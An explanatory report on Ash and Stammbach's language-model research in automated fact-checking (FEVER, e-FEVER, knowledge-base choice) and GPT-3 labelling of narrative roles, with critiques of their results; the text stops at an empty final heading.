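# Elliott Ash and Dominik Stammbach on language models for fact-checking and narrative roles

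## What problems do Ash and Stammbach's papers address?

Automated text analysis uses computer programs to sort and label more documents than a person could read. Elliott Ash, an economist and lawyer at ETH Zurich, and Dominik Stammbach, his former doctoral student, have worked together on two of its tasks. One is claim checking, which means deciding whether evidence supports a statement, refutes it or does neither. The other is identifying whom a text presents as hero, villain and victim. For both tasks they use language models, which are programs that can classify or generate text after being trained on large amounts of it. Their main papers date from 2020 to 2024.

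Ash is an associate professor at ETH Zurich, where he works across law, economics and data science. Most of his research uses text as data, according to his page *About Elliott Ash*. Stammbach finished his thesis under Ash and the computer scientist Mrinmaya Sachan in 2024. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where he works on how AI can assist public defenders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dominik Stammbach*. Maria Antoniak co-wrote the paper on narrative roles with them while at Cornell, and has been an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder since 2025, according to Antoniak's *Curriculum Vitæ*.

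### Checking a claim

A professional fact-checker can spend hours or days on a single claim, searching for sources, judging their reliability and comparing them. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, trace the usual way of automating this work to a 2014 proposal to break it into a sequence of smaller language tasks. Ash and Stammbach's system follows that plan. Suppose a mayor says in a speech, "I believe the Arlen Bridge, which opened in 2011, is the finest in the country."

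A person or a program has to notice that the mayor's sentence contains something to check. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which Stammbach and Ash co-wrote, defines a factual claim as a statement that explicitly presents some verifiable fact, even if it also contains opinion. The mayor's sentence meets this definition because it includes a date, though "the finest in the country" gives a checker nothing specific to look up. Other researchers look instead for "check-worthy" claims, meaning those whose truth the general public would want to know. A bridge's opening date might well fail that test. But Guo and colleagues point out that check-worthiness varies between social groups and over time, which makes it hard to train a program to recognize it. Suppose, then, that the claim "The Arlen Bridge opened in 2011" is selected for checking.

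The system then searches a knowledge base, a collection of trusted documents such as Wikipedia, for the few documents most likely to help, because no classifier of the time could take in a whole knowledge base at once. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, 2021) describes a version that uses BM25, a standard search formula, to rank every document by the words it shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. The system keeps the top five. For the claim about the bridge, these might be the articles on the bridge, the town and the river, plus two useless ones about other bridges.

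Most sentences in those five documents have nothing to do with the opening date. The system therefore splits the documents into sentences and scores each one from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it is evidence about the claim. The five highest-scoring sentences across all five documents become the evidence. Suppose one of them reads, "The Arlen Bridge opened to traffic in May 2014, three years behind schedule."

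The system then joins the claim and the five sentences into one string and computes a probability for each of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The right verdict here is "refuted". If the best sentence had been "Work on the bridge began in 2008", the right verdict would have been "not enough information", because a bridge begun in 2008 could have opened in 2011 or 2014.

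The verdict is a function *y*(*x*, *b*(*x*, *B*)), where *x* is the claim, *B* is the knowledge base and *b*(*x*, *B*) is the set of five selected sentences. The verdict depends on the knowledge base only through those five sentences, so if the search misses the article on the bridge, the verdict step cannot recover it.

The last step is to explain the verdict in a short text, such as "The bridge opened in 2014, not in 2011." Guo and colleagues argue that showing readers the evidence sentences is a weak substitute, because an explanation should also show how the evidence leads to the verdict. They add that a good explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is wrong, which a fluent, convincing text can fail to do. There is some evidence that explanations still help readers. In human evaluations reported in *Predicting and Explaining Truthfulness* (2021), generated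 explanations made people better at spotting misinformation and also more sceptical about claims.

That paper uses Stammbach and Ash's 2020 definition of the whole task, which is to determine whether a statement is true *with respect to the evidence*. The system does not check whether the encyclopedia is right about the bridge, so if the article gives the wrong year, the verdict will be wrong too. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

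### FEVER

Training and scoring such a system requires many claims with known answers. Stammbach's work relies mostly on FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Earlier datasets that paired claims with evidence held only a few hundred claims.

They made and labeled the claims in two stages. In the first, annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims from it, each containing one piece of information. They then altered these claims by paraphrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or swapping something in them for a similar or dissimilar thing. In the second stage, annotators who did not know the original sentence gave each claim one of the three verdicts. For "supported" and "refuted", they also marked the sentences that justified the verdict. About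 17% of the claims needed more than one sentence as evidence. For example, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires a sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, giving that county's population rank.

The third verdict, "not enough information", covers some claims that many people would consider refuted. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to treat this as refuting the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to fill the gap from their own knowledge. A system trained on FEVER learns to label claims in the same way.

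The human labels are good but imperfect. Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The authors also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% correct. Most of the errors were in the choice of evidence, and only four examples had the wrong verdict.

FEVER's main score gives a system credit for a supported or refuted claim only if it returns the right evidence as well as the right verdict. In 2018, the first system that Thorne and colleagues built got 50.91% of verdicts right on a test set where guessing would get about 33%, but only 31.87% when they also required correct evidence. More than a third of its right verdicts therefore came without the right evidence. This gap is why papers on FEVER so often report accuracy both with and without the evidence requirement.

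FEVER leaves out the first and last steps of fact-checking, detecting claims and explaining verdicts. It supplies the claims, and its answers contain only a verdict and evidence sentences. Stammbach and Ash's e-FEVER addresses explanation, and AFaCTA addresses detection. FEVER's claims also come from the same encyclopedia that the system searches, which makes the task easier, and the knowledge-base study removes that advantage.

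### Heroes, villains and victims

A text can be accurate in every sentence and still push its reader towards a conclusion by casting people as heroes, villains or victims. Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022) study this casting in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*. They call the part that a text gives to a person or group a character role. This report uses "narrative role" to mean the part of hero, villain or victim.

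They credit the three roles to Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who in 1928 broke Russian folktales down into recurring elements. This gives Propp slightly too much credit, because the victim is not a separate role among the seven he found, which include the hero, the villain and a "false hero" who claims the hero's reward. The three roles in their present form owe at least as much to the narrative policy framework, an approach to studying politics that its founders named in 2010. In this framework, a policy story has a setting, characters, a plot and a moral, which is the policy the storyteller wants. The victim suffers from the problem, the villain causes it, on purpose or not, and the hero fixes it or promises to.

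A writer who assigns these roles therefore argues that the villain is the source of the problem and that the hero should be trusted with the solution. Three roles may not be enough. A research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG, 2026) describes a proposed fourth, the "loser", who has no direct part in the problem but suffers from the solution. A coal miner in a story about climate policy might be one.

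Two writers can cast the same actor in different roles. For example, a company drills for gas near a Colorado town. One columnist writes that the company is endangering the town's water and that an environmental group has gone to court to stop it. Another writes that the company is bringing jobs and cleaner fuel to a struggling town while activists try to shut it down. The company is the villain in the first column and the hero in the second, though the writers may not disagree about any checkable fact.

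Real coverage is less symmetrical. Blair and McCormack, whose hand-labelled newspaper articles Stammbach and colleagues reuse, compared a liberal and a conservative outlet on fracking, the practice of forcing fluid into rock to release oil or gas. Both outlets presented the public as the victim and the oil and gas industry as the villain, so counting only villains would have shown no difference between them. But they differed on the hero, who was often an environmental organisation in the liberal outlet and some particular actor from the oil and gas industry in the conservative one.

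Social scientists count the roles in stories because they suspect that these stories change what governments do. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018), writing about the narrative policy framework, give two reasons to study narratives. Policy debates take place through them, in legislatures as well as on blogs and Twitter, and scholars often assert that they affect policy at several points, from the decision to its later evaluation. Supporting that assertion requires evidence from many texts, over years and across parties. Labelling them by hand is slow, and a language model can speed up the work.

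Fact-checking the mayor's claim about the bridge requires a record outside the speech, while identifying the hero of a column requires only the column, and careful readers may disagree about the answer. When a program labels the gas company a villain, the label describes the columnist's point of view and is not a finding about the company.

### Classifiers and text generators

The papers use two kinds of language model. One kind, a classifier, takes in a text and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. The usual starting points are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version from 2019. These models are first trained on a large amount of ordinary text to predict blanked-out words. Researchers then fine-tune them by running labelled examples through them and adjusting their internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs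 come close to the human labels.

The claim-checking system contains two fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, one that scores sentences as evidence and one that gives the verdict. FEVER provides about 145,000 labelled claims for training. A program can score the classifiers' answers automatically because they always come from the same short list. But people have to produce the labels, and nobody has labelled the hero and villain in that many newspaper articles.

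A text generator such as GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, continues a text by computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adding it, and repeating. The user steers it with a prompt, which is the text it continues. To find the villain in an article, Stammbach and colleagues wrote the question "Who is the villain in the following text?", pasted in the article, and ended with the word "Villain" and a colon, so that the most likely continuation was an answer.

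That is a zero-shot prompt, which gives instructions but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of them. Here it might show three short articles, each followed by the name of its villain, before the article the researcher wants labelled. Unlike fine-tuning, few-shot prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next prompt has to include the examples again.

Using a generative model may save a researcher time on labelling but add work later, when its answers have to be sorted. Blair and McCormack sorted every hero, villain and victim into four categories: the public, the government, environmental organisations, and the oil and gas industry. A classifier trained on those categories could return only one of the four. When given a letter that defended fracking, GPT-3 named the person questioning it as the villain. That reading is sensible but matches none of the four categories,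 so somebody has to decide where it belongs. A narrower prompt avoids some of this work. Ni and colleagues, for example, use GPT-4 as a classifier by asking it whether a sentence contains verifiable information.

### The papers and their models

The bibliography *Dominik Stammbach* lists at least 28 papers from 2019 to 2025, many of them on law or climate. These are the works that matter here:

- 2020: *e-FEVER*, by Stammbach and Ash, on explanations for verdicts on FEVER claims.
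- 2021: *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, by Stammbach, Boya Zhang and Ash, on running one claim-checking system with different knowledge bases. A journal version followed in 2023.
- 2022: *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, by Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash, on narrative roles in news articles, film plots and presidential speeches.
- 2023: *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, by Stammbach, Sachan, Ash and two others, on judging the topics that a statistical program finds in a collection of texts.
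- 2024: *AFaCTA*, by Jingwei Ni, Minjing Shi, Stammbach, Ash and two others, on finding factual claims in political speeches.
- 2024: *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, by Stammbach and others, on models that can express a range of political positions.
- 2024: *Towards Data-Centric Automated Fact Checking*, Stammbach's thesis. "Data-centric" means looking for improvement in the data, such as the knowledge base, while leaving the model alone.

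The study of narrative roles used two sizes of the long-superseded GPT-3, davinci and curie, both of which OpenAI shut down on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. The GPT-4 version from June 2023, which Ni and colleagues appear to have used, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. The scores in these papers therefore show what particular models could do at the time, and a low score is little evidence of how a current model would do on the same texts. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3 experiments on the original model through OpenAI's service, but other researchers can still run the claim-checking system because Stammbach published its code and fine-tuned models.

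## How well does the fact-checking system judge claims and explain its verdicts?

Stammbach and Ash's e-FEVER (2020) is a system that explains its verdicts on FEVER claims, and the name also refers to the dataset of explanations it produced. The verdicts come from an improved version of DOMLIN, which Stammbach and Guenter Neumann had entered in a FEVER competition the year before. It finds Wikipedia pages, follows their hyperlinks to further pages, and uses two classifiers to select the evidence and choose the verdict. GPT-3 then writes the explanation, a short summary of how the evidence bears on the claim, from a few-shot prompt that includes the claim and its evidence.

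One claim in the dataset is "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing." The system retrieved a sentence that calls Leigh an author and another that credits her with four books. The explanation in e-FEVER reads, "Janet Leigh was capable of writing." That is correct, but it only reverses the claim and leaves out the books, the evidence that would persuade a doubtful reader.

The dataset has 50,000 examples from FEVER's training claims and 17,687 from its development claims, which researchers use to test a system while building it. When GPT-3 classified the evidence as insufficient, it returned a standard "null" explanation. In *E-BART*, Brand, Roitero and colleagues removed the null explanations, about 19% of the training examples, which left 40,702. GPT-3 and the verdict classifier work separately, so a claim can get the verdict "supported" together with a null explanation.

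Stammbach and Ash also had the system judge claims from the summaries instead of the evidence sentences. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), it performed well on the development claims, which the reviewers take as a sign that the summaries are of high quality. But good accuracy on FEVER is weaker evidence of summary quality than it seems. The same review describes a classifier that saw only the claims and came within 8 percentage points of a system that used both claims and evidence. A classifier can apparently judge many claims correctly from their wording and from facts it learned in training, so it can reach the right verdict even when the summary is poor.

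### Does the explanation give the reason for the verdict?

In e-FEVER, GPT-3 writes its summary without access to the workings of the classifier that chose the verdict. It would write the same summary even if the classifier had reacted to a stray word in the claim, so the summary may not give the actual reason for the verdict, which readers expect. Brand and colleagues object that such systems do not explain their own decisions and leave the verdict model opaque.

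Their alternative, E-BART, does both jobs with one model. It takes in the claim and the evidence and generates the explanation piece by piece. It then processes the finished explanation once more and computes the verdict from the result, so the verdict depends partly on the explanation. During training, the researchers minimized a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = *α* *L*(explanation) + (1 − *α*) *L*(verdict)

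Here *α* sets how much the explanation counts. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, had already trained one model jointly for both tasks, but its explanations consisted of sentences copied from the evidence.

E-BART's verdicts were good for the time. It used evidence that DOMLIN had retrieved and got 75% of FEVER's development claims right, compared with 72.1% for the original DOMLIN. To measure the effect of joint training, Brand and colleagues compared E-BART with two separate BART models, one for verdicts and one for explanations. On the e-FEVER development claims without null explanations, E-BART got 78.2% of verdicts right and the separate models got 78.9%.

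They then trained another model, the judge, to predict the verdict from only the claim and the explanation. If an explanation fits its verdict, the judge should reach the same verdict. It did so for 86.8% of E-BART's answers and 85.8% of the separate models' answers. Brand and colleagues say this is not conclusive proof, and one percentage point is a small gain. The test also measures only whether an explanation fits the verdict, not whether it is the reason for it. E-BART learned to explain by imitating GPT-3's summaries, which contain no information about how E-BART works.

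In one of Brand and colleagues' own examples, E-BART's explanation conflicts with its verdict. The claim is that CBS is the network that aired *The Millers*, and the evidence includes a sentence saying that the series ran for two seasons on CBS. E-BART correctly judged the claim "supported", but its explanation was that the series aired on CBS and that the evidence "does not say whether it was the network that aired it". The evidence does settle the claim, though Brand and colleagues present this example as a sign that the model can express a lack of evidence. Anyone who read only the explanation would expect the verdict "not enough information".

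Sometimes the human label is doubtful. Another claim says that the film *Marnie* "was directed by someone who was 'The Master of Nothing'". The evidence names Alfred Hitchcock as the director and adds that people sometimes called him "The Master of Suspense". FEVER's label is "not enough information", while E-BART's verdict was "refuted". Brand and colleagues side with their model, as most readers probably would. But FEVER's label is consistent with the rule that kept its annotators from refuting "Shakira is Canadian", since a director can have two nicknames. Because of cases like this, the researchers also report accuracy without the "not enough information" claims, where E-BART reached 87.2%. Excluding those claims removes some bad labels, but it also removes many claims that were simply hard.

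### What readers and fact-checkers get from an explanation

Even an explanation that misdescribes the classifier might help a reader. Brand and colleagues tested whether E-BART's explanations helped paid online workers judge FEVER claims true or false. One group saw only the claim, and another also saw the explanation. Ten people in each group judged each claim, for 520 judgments per group, half of them on true claims.

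| | Claim only | Claim and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims judged true | 122 of 260 | 93 of 260 |
| True claims judged false | 34 of 260 | 47 of 260 |
| All judgments correct | 364 of 520 | 380 of 520 |

With the explanations, people made 29 fewer errors on false claims but 13 more on true ones. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, a statistically significant but modest gain, and part of the change was that people became more willing to call claims false in general. The accuracy of the majority opinion among the ten people judging each claim rose from 83% to 90%.

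Nobody in the experiment saw the evidence sentences, so the results cannot show that a generated explanation is better than the evidence itself. This comparison matters more now that commercial search services, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes, increasingly give users both an explanation and links to sources. The worry is overreliance, where people accept a wrong answer because it comes with a convincing explanation.

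Professionals ask for more than a summary. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviewees needed explanations that trace the model's reasoning, point to specific evidence, and show uncertainty and missing information, so that another person could repeat the check. The sample is small, but Warren and colleagues also cite a supporting experiment in which free-text explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists. e-FEVER does poorly by these standards. Its null explanations flag missing information only crudely, and the summaries that Brand and colleagues print do not indicate which sentence supports what.

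Adding citations would help only if the citations were right. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a hundred claims with their verdicts and numbered evidence passages, and asked for explanations that cited the passages. They then hid the citations to one passage and asked people which sentences ought to cite it. They measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the annotator's picks that match the model's citations) and recall (the share of the model's citations that the annotator picked). If the model cited the passage in two sentences and an annotator picked those two and one more, precision would be 2/3, recall 1 and F1 0.8. GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected it.

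These human scores cover only one passage per explanation. Xing and colleagues also had language models check every passage, and the ranking reversed. GPT-4 judged all the citations accurate in 31% of its own explanations when people had selected the evidence, but in only 9% when it had selected the evidence itself. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since GPT-3.5 gave 66% and 35%, but all six checkers rated GPT-4's citations more accurate with human-selected evidence.

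Longer evidence lists probably account for part of that gap. GPT-4 selected about five passages per claim, while people selected about three, and each extra passage is another chance for a wrong citation. If every passage had the same independent chance of being cited correctly, the longer lists alone would lower 31% to roughly 15%. The remaining difference suggests that the choice of evidence affects the explanation as well as the verdict, and no person makes that choice in a fully automatic system like e-FEVER.

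### Changing the knowledge base

In their knowledge-base study, Stammbach and colleagues varied the documents the 2020 system could search, without training it further. They replaced its Wikipedia-specific page search with BM25, a word-matching formula that works on any collection. The four knowledge bases were the introductions of 5.4 million Wikipedia articles, about 77 million scientific abstracts, 1.9 million *New York Times* articles, and the web, represented by the preview snippets in Google's search results.

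The system's verdict on the claim "Global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction", which has the human label "supported", depended on the source of evidence. From Wikipedia, the system retrieved a sentence saying that rising temperatures endanger species such as the polar bear, a headline about bear hunting, and a sentence about the possible extinction of bees. Its verdict was "not enough information". From the scientific abstracts, it retrieved a prediction that polar bears will largely disappear from the southern parts of their range by mid-century, and two sentences describing the bear as the best-known species that global warming threatens. This time the verdict was "supported". The same classifier made both decisions, and the difference in evidence was not huge, since a lenient reader might have accepted the Wikipedia sentence.

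Stammbach and colleagues ran the system on FEVER and five other sets of claims. SciFact contains claims that experts wrote from scientific papers, and Climate-FEVER contains claims about climate change. A third set has 70 true or false statements from the 2016 US presidential and vice-presidential debates, and a fourth has claims made from search-engine queries. The fifth, Fool Me Twice, takes its claims from a game in which players try to write statements that are hard to check. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

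| Knowledge base | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Debates | Search queries | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74 | 39 | 43 | 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 31 | 9 |
| *New York Times* | 55 | 39 | 43 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| Google | 72 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 61 | 40 |
| All four together | 75 | 59 | 47 | 21 | 54 | 41 |
| No evidence | 38 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

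The SciFact results best support the study's thesis. The system did barely better with Wikipedia than with no evidence, but it reached 60% with scientific abstracts, about as good as baseline systems that other researchers had trained on SciFact. A person who wants to check claims in a new field may therefore get further by finding the right documents than by training a new model.

How much a specialist source improves accuracy depends on the system and the claims. When Stammbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with another FEVER system, moving from Wikipedia to scientific abstracts raised accuracy on SciFact only from 41% to 46%. On Climate-FEVER, the abstracts beat Wikipedia by two points, which is within the margin of error. In *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2021) tested a collection of climate research and reports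 from the UN's climate panel on the same dataset and found no advantage over Wikipedia. Their best model got 59% of verdicts right with Wikipedia and 55% with the specialist collection. They suspect that the specialist collection was too small, at 123,000 passages against Wikipedia's 21 million, and that the test favoured Wikipedia because Climate-FEVER's evidence came from there.

When the system is wrong, it usually returns "not enough information". Averaged over all the single-source experiments, 55 of every 100 verdicts were wrong, and 47 of those 55 were "not enough information" for claims that humans had labeled supported or refuted. Only three in 100 confused "supported" with "refuted". If none of the five selected sentences bears on the claim, "not enough information" is the right verdict given the evidence the system has. Stammbach and colleagues find it reassuring that the system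 defaults to this verdict.

Searching all the sources at once did little better than searching the best single source, and sometimes did worse. The pooled system drew on more documents but still kept only five sentences, so irrelevant sentences could push out useful ones. One SciFact claim said that a stem-cell treatment causes more opportunistic infections than a certain antibody therapy. Using only the abstracts, the system found the original study, which reported a *lower* risk, and correctly refuted the claim. In the pooled search, Google snippets about other drugs, full of the same medical terms, got the highest evidence scores, and the verdict changed to "not enough information".

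Stammbach and colleagues tested whether two signals that the system already produces could show which source suits a new set of claims before anyone has labelled them. One was the BM25 score of the best-matching document, which measures the words it shares with the claim. Across the combinations of claims and sources, this score had almost no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of −0.05), because a document can share many words with a claim without settling it. Scientific abstracts matched the debate claims with an average score of 25.0, compared with 16.7 for Wikipedia on FEVER, but accuracy was 1% on the debate claims and 74% on FEVER.

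The other signal was the confidence of the evidence selector, a classifier trained on FEVER to score each sentence as evidence, given the claim. This confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Choosing the source with the highest average confidence for each set of claims gave a mean accuracy of 51%, compared with 47% for always using Google and 50% for pooling.

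On the debate claims, the system was no longer cautious, and its confidence no longer indicated accuracy. With Google, the selector's average confidence was 0.59, the highest in the study, but only 26% of the verdicts were right. The system did not identify a single false claim. About half of all the debate claims were false ones that it labelled "supported". A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 69%. With only 70 claims, the 26% has a margin of error of about ten points, but accuracy would still be poor at the top of that range.

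Stammbach and colleagues blame the difference between political speech and the language of their sources. Another likely cause is that some sources quote the claim being checked, a problem the team touches on when it suggests removing quotations from the *New York Times* collection. One of the false debate claims was that independent analysts said Hillary Clinton's plan would "grow the economy by 10.5 million jobs". A web search for those words is likely to turn up pages that report Clinton saying them. A classifier that compares sentences can mistake a page that repeats a claim for one that confirms it, which would explain the selector's confidence.

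### Automated fact-checking in 2026

Current language models depend less on a knowledge base than Stammbach and Ash's classifier, which almost always returned "not enough information" when it had no evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes tests in which models settled many claims from their training alone, with no evidence in the prompt. Adding material to the prompt did not reliably help, because accuracy also depended on how the researchers arranged it. A model that can answer from its training may cite a passage that played no part in its verdict, so the objection to e-FEVER's explanations now applies even when the same model judges the claim and explains the verdict.

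Explanations have also grown longer. In 2026, CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, added a task in which systems write a full fact-checking article (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026). The organizers supply the claim, the verdict and the source documents, and score the articles partly on whether the citations are accurate and complete, which is close to what Warren's fact-checkers wanted.

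*GauntletScore* (2026) notes that leading models add unsupported claims even when given the source, and cites an October 2026 leaderboard that put the hallucination rates of the latest models from four major developers between 6.5% and 19.2%. By November, a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content. In September, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a human verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

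## Can GPT-3 identify heroes, villains and victims without training data?

Stammbach and colleagues treated labeling narrative roles as a reading comprehension task. They gave GPT-3 each text three times, using one zero-shot prompt each for the villain, the hero and the victim. Because the prompts are separate, GPT-3 can give the same answer to all three.

Their example is a letter defending fracking. The writer argues that studies have found no contaminated groundwater, and that a ban would deprive New York of natural gas and thousands of jobs. GPT-3 named the writer as the hero, the person questioning fracking as the villain, and "The New York consumers" as the victim. These are good answers to a fairly hard question, since the writer never uses the words "hero", "villain" or "victim" and refers to the opponent only as "you".

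A program that looks for names would find no villain in that letter. Stammbach and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an older method that works roughly this way, published by Gomez-Zara, Boon and Birnbaum in 2018. It picks out the named people, places and organisations in a news article, then assigns each one a role using the positive or negative tone of the surrounding words and a dictionary of words associated with each role. Stammbach and colleagues could not find the original code and ran another programmer's version, so the original might have scored differently.

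### The fracking articles

The main test used 66 articles about fracking published between 2008 and 2013 in the *Boulder Daily Camera*, a Colorado newspaper. Blair and McCormack had already labelled them by hand, finding 20 heroes, 20 victims and 17 villains. Stammbach and colleagues could not obtain the articles from the other newspaper Blair and McCormack studied, so they could not check whether GPT-3 would find the difference between the two newspapers' heroes, which is the kind of result a social scientist would want from it.

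The table gives the percentage of human labels that each method matched. The last column shows the result of always naming environmental organisations as the hero, the public as the victim and the oil and gas industry as the villain. Those are the most common labels in the study's appendix.

| Role | Human labels | GPT-3 | Dictionary method | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 20 | 50% | 15% | 60% |
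| Victim | 20 | 90% | 65% | 95% |
| Villain | 17 | 47% | 18% | 65% |
| All | 57 | 63% | 33% | 74% |

GPT-3 matched 36 labels and the dictionary method 19. Stammbach and colleagues call their approach "over twice as accurate", but the ratio is 1.9.

The guesser beats both methods in every row. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which had no access to the labels that the guesses come from, but the guesser's higher scores mean that 63% is not much evidence that GPT-3 followed the articles. The informative cases are the 15 labels that depart from the usual casting, where the guesser scores zero. GPT-3 matched five of them. One was Jared Polis, a congressman who had asked oil and gas companies to stop suing the communities he represented. The human coders had labelled him as a hero from the federal government.

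The researchers decided by hand whether each of GPT-3's answers matched the human label. Most decisions were easy, such as counting the drilling company Encana as the oil and gas industry. One questionable decision concerned an article announcing a debate on fracking between Elise Jones, a county commissioner, and John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado. GPT-3 named Jones as the hero, the victim and the villain. The human labels were local government for the hero and state government for the villain, who was presumably Hickenlooper. Stammbach and colleagues counted Jones as correct for both roles, which makes sense only if all levels of government are one category. If Jones is not accepted as the villain, GPT-3's score for villains falls from 47% to 41% and its overall score to 61%.

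Some of the human labels are also odd. In an article about canvassers for an anti-fracking campaign, the annotators labelled environmental organisations as both the hero and the villain. Another article has two hero labels, the public and environmental organisations, so GPT-3's single answer, a local group called Erie Rising, could match only one.

### Articles without a villain

Sixty-six articles and three roles make 198 combinations. The human coders found a role in fewer than a third of them, but GPT-3 gave an answer for all but one, according to the appendix. Stammbach and colleagues scored only the combinations with a human label and discarded the rest. If every discarded answer counts as wrong and the article with two hero labels counts as a single case, GPT-3 was right in 36 of 198 cases. That gives a precision of only 18%, with a recall of 63%.

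The 18% is probably too harsh, since a coder may leave out a minor villain whom another reader would accept. But anyone who runs the method on new articles has no human labels to show which answers to discard. A count of how often a newspaper casts the oil industry as the villain would therefore include the false villains.

Stammbach and colleagues call this perhaps their most important limitation, and say that the scores would be "much worse" with the other articles included. They suggest letting the model answer "not applicable", first asking whether the text contains the role, or adding solved examples to the prompt.

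### Disney films

The second test used Wikipedia's plot summaries of eleven well-known Disney films, which gave 33 answers. GPT-3 named Scar as the villain of *The Lion King* and Mufasa as the victim, and it identified Captain Hook, Cruella de Vil and Maleficent as villains. A few answers are arguable, such as naming Roger Dearly the hero of *101 Dalmatians* when the dogs do most of the rescuing. Stammbach and colleagues did the judging themselves and found all 33 answers defensible.

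It is unclear whether this measures reading or recall. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia, books and a large part of the web, so it very likely contained these summaries and many other descriptions of the same films. A model that had learned that Jafar is the villain of *Aladdin* could answer correctly without using the summary in the prompt. Changing the characters' names, or using films released after GPT-3's training, would have helped to separate reading from recall.

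"Not indefensible" is also a lenient standard. In six of the eleven films, GPT-3 named the same character as both hero and victim. That suits Cinderella, but a program that named the main character twice would have given the same answers.

### State of the Union addresses

The third test had no reference answers to compare with. Stammbach and colleagues split the State of the Union addresses from 2001 to 2018 into 1,379 paragraphs, averaging 73 words, and asked GPT-3 for the hero, villain and victim of each. To save money, they used the smaller curie model, which has 13 billion parameters compared with davinci's 175 billion.

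This produced hundreds of different answers for each role, many occurring only once. To group them, the researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar lists. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the answers into 20 clusters. They chose 20 after looking at the results for several numbers of clusters.

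They then measured how strongly each cluster leaned towards one party, using the log odds ratio. Let *p* be the share of Republican presidents' paragraphs whose answer falls in a cluster, and *q* the same share for Democratic presidents. In its usual form the ratio is

log odds ratio = ln( [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)] )

The log odds ratio is zero if the cluster is equally common in both parties' speeches, positive if more common among Republicans, and negative if more common among Democrats. For example, if *p* is 10% and *q* is 4%, the odds are 0.111 and 0.042, their ratio is about 2.7, and the logarithm is about 1. The table shows the most partisan clusters for each role.

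| Role | Most Democratic cluster | Most Republican cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | Average Americans (−0.88) | Soldiers and veterans (1.0) |
| Victim | Students and schools (−1.43) | Mostly Iraqi officials and forces (1.42) |
| Villain | Schools and the school system (−1.37) | Mostly terrorist groups (1.81) |

The Republican column looks like a sensible summary of George W. Bush's speeches about Iraq and terrorism, but the clusters contain some strange answers. The Republican victims include Bashar al-Assad and the ISIS leader al-Baghdadi, and the Republican villains include "Marines". The Democratic villains include a teacher who comes in early because a pupil "might someday cure a disease".

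Stammbach and colleagues find it intriguing that the Democrats' victims and villains both come from the education system. This may be because the model, as they report, often gave one actor all three roles when a paragraph mentioned only one. A paragraph about schools would then produce a school as both victim and villain, and the clusters would show what each president talked about more than whom he praised or blamed. They could have tested this by clustering all the actors in each paragraph, whatever their role.

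The comparison also cannot separate the effect of party from the effect of events during each presidency. Barack Obama is the only Democrat in the period, and the Republicans are Bush and Donald Trump. Bush was president on September 11, 2001 and started the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so a Democrat in office at the time might well have talked about soldiers and terrorists too. And because the table shows the most extreme of 20 clusters, some gap would appear even if the two parties' speeches differed only by chance.

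Stammbach and colleagues add three general cautions. Small changes to a prompt can change the answers. GPT-3 has its own biases, such as a tendency to write feminine characters as less powerful, which could distort a measurement of an author's bias. And although processing the speeches cost only nine dollars with the smaller model, most academics could not have afforded to run the method on something as large as the *Congressional Record*. The researchers call their results a proof of concept and say the method is not yet certain to be good enough for social science.

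### Later tests

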